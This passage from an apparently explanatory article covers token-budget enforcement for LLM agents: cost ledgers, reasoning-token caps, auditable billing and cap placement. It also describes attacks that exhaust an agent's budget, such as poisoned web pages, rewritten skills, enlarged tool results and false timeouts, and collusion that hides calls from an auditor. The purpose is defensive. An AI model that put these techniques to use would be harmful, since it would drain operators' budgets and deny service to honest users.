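The reported cost c can also be wrong. If it is too low, the ledger releases tokens that the agent has already used. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions for each of several degrees of under-reporting:

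| Provider reports | Sessions over budget | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| The full cost | 0 | 0% |
| Half the cost | 666 | 13.9% |
| A fifth of the cost | 1,000 | 137.9% |
| A tenth of the cost | 1,000 | 354.4% |

In a matched run where a fifth of the cost was reported, comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls cut the average excess from 138 to 22.9 percent. A scaffold can avoid relying on usage reports by never releasing the unused part of a call's quote, but it then counts every call at its full quote.

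If the usage report for a cancelled reply never arrives, the scaffold should keep the whole quote reserved until billing records show the true cost. This lets an attacker who can cause timeouts tie up the budget with calls that return nothing.

Hidden reasoning tokens could invalidate the proof. Khan writes that providers bill for reasoning tokens that the output cap does not limit, and excludes reasoning models from the library's guarantee. If this is true of a model, a call can cost more than its quote. For some models, though, the cap seems to include reasoning tokens, since in Yao's experiments reasoning used up the output allowance and left no room for an answer.

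A company should therefore check the provider's current documentation for the exact model and setting it uses. It can test whether the output cap covers reasoning tokens by setting a low cap, sending a problem that needs long reasoning, and comparing the output tokens on the bill with the cap. If the provider limits reasoning separately to R tokens, the quote becomes the sum of the prompt tokens, R and the output cap.

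If a reported cost exceeds the quote, Chen and colleagues' gateway blocks further calls and ends the run. Their guarantee does not cover such a run, because the excess may already have put it over budget.

### Bills that an auditor can check

A company that reaches its models through an intermediary must also check that the intermediary doesn't charge for one model and use a cheaper one, or count one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, which is meant to expose both problems. The user signs an authorisation with limits on calls and spending. The agent software, the intermediary and the provider then sign each handover of a call. An auditor matches the calls that the provider accepted with the receipts, one to one, and recalculates the bill.

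The provider can support its token counts with evidence from protected hardware or with a cryptographic proof. It can postpone the proof until someone requests an audit if it commits to the underlying data beforehand. For a request with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the processing before the audit from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. Signatures and other records added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request.

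In tests with altered bills and records, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts. A simpler scheme that cross-checked signed records also rejected them all, so these tests do not show a benefit from the more elaborate evidence. The full design calls for evidence that the token counts match what the model did. The proofs that Du and colleagues measured cover only the calculation from recorded counts to charges and some links between records. They would catch a wrong charge but not a provider that recorded too many tokens.

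Another limit is that the auditor did not detect collusion in tests. It accepted all 500 cases in which the agent software and the intermediary jointly hid a call, and all 500 in which the provider also helped them produce consistent records.

An audit also happens after the money is spent, so it can confirm the costs settled in the ledger but cannot replace the check before a call. A bill can also be correct even if the work was useless. For example, a poisoned web page can make a model reason at length about an unrelated problem, and the provider would correctly charge for the tokens it generated.

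### Where a cap has to sit

A cap limits a stage's work only if it applies before the work happens. Gu and colleagues illustrate their distinction between admission and emission caps with programs that find objects in camera images. Such a program proposes boxes and then removes duplicates, and the removal is slow when there are many boxes. In one test, lowering the maximum number of final boxes to 10 reduced the output on attacked images from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. But this emission cap applies after duplicates are removed, so the result doesn't show that the slow step did any less work.

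An admission cap worked better in a program that tracks objects from frame to frame. Limiting the number of items that entered the matching step cut the tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. The cap could not reduce the time spent on earlier steps, and in a test with a different tracker, one such step took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds.

In the support agent, cutting search results to 4,000 tokens is an admission cap for the next model call but only an emission cap for the database, which may already have retrieved every order. Limiting the database's work requires a limit in the query. Similarly, a cap on the length of a sub-agent's answer doesn't limit how many tokens the sub-agent uses to produce it. A model call's output cap limits the work of generating text, but reading the prompt needs a separate limit.

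### When the budget stops honest work

With exact token counts and one call at a time, reservation costs very little. Chen and colleagues calculate the budget that a run needs in order to finish:

```
the larger of    the total cost of all calls
and              the largest value of  (cost of earlier calls + quote of the next call)
```

If the support agent makes 20 calls with 500-token replies and an output cap of 2,000 tokens per call, the run uses 450,000 tokens but needs a budget of 451,500. The extra 1,500 tokens are the last call's unused allowance, because the scaffold recovers the unused allowances from earlier calls in time to use them on later ones.

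Loose estimates leave a larger share of a small budget unspent. Khan connected the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave it 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. The average call cost about 0.18 cents, but the library reserved about 1 cent for each. With 0.96 cents left, it could not reserve enough for another call, although that amount would probably have paid for five more. When four sub-agents shared the same budget, they made 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls, because the pool served requests in order of arrival.

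A hard limit also gives an attacker a way to stop the agent, as in the test with rewritten skills, where capped agents left many tasks unfinished. The recovery pool reduces this problem considerably. Averaged over all strengths of attack, the system of Chen and colleagues completed these shares of its tasks:

| Attack | Without the recovery pool | With the recovery pool |
|---|---|---|
| Added messages | 21% | 58% |
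| Enlarged tool results | 23% | 64% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% |

Even with the pool, these figures are well below the 76 percent of tasks that the agent completed without an attack. Under the strongest attack with added messages, the agent completed 43 percent of tasks with enforcement and 57 percent without it. In that case, enforcement reduced token use by about a fifth and the number of completed tasks by a quarter.

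If customers share a budget, one of them can use it up for everyone. With a company-wide limit of 10 million tokens a day and a limit of 1.24 million per ticket, eight hostile tickets can use 9.92 million. A limit per customer helps until the attacker opens many accounts. Gu and colleagues report a trade-off in defending a server shared by many small devices against such an attack. Limiting total requests from unauthenticated users cut the 99th-percentile response time for honest users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it raised the share of honest unauthenticated requests that the server rejected from 2.8 to 52.1 percent.

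Developers therefore need to design the response to an exhausted budget as carefully as the limit itself. The support agent can pass the ticket to a person, and ordinary code should handle this step so that it still works when no tokens are left. An attacker can still deliberately trigger handovers to fill the staff's queue, so the company may need to limit how many tickets one customer can open.
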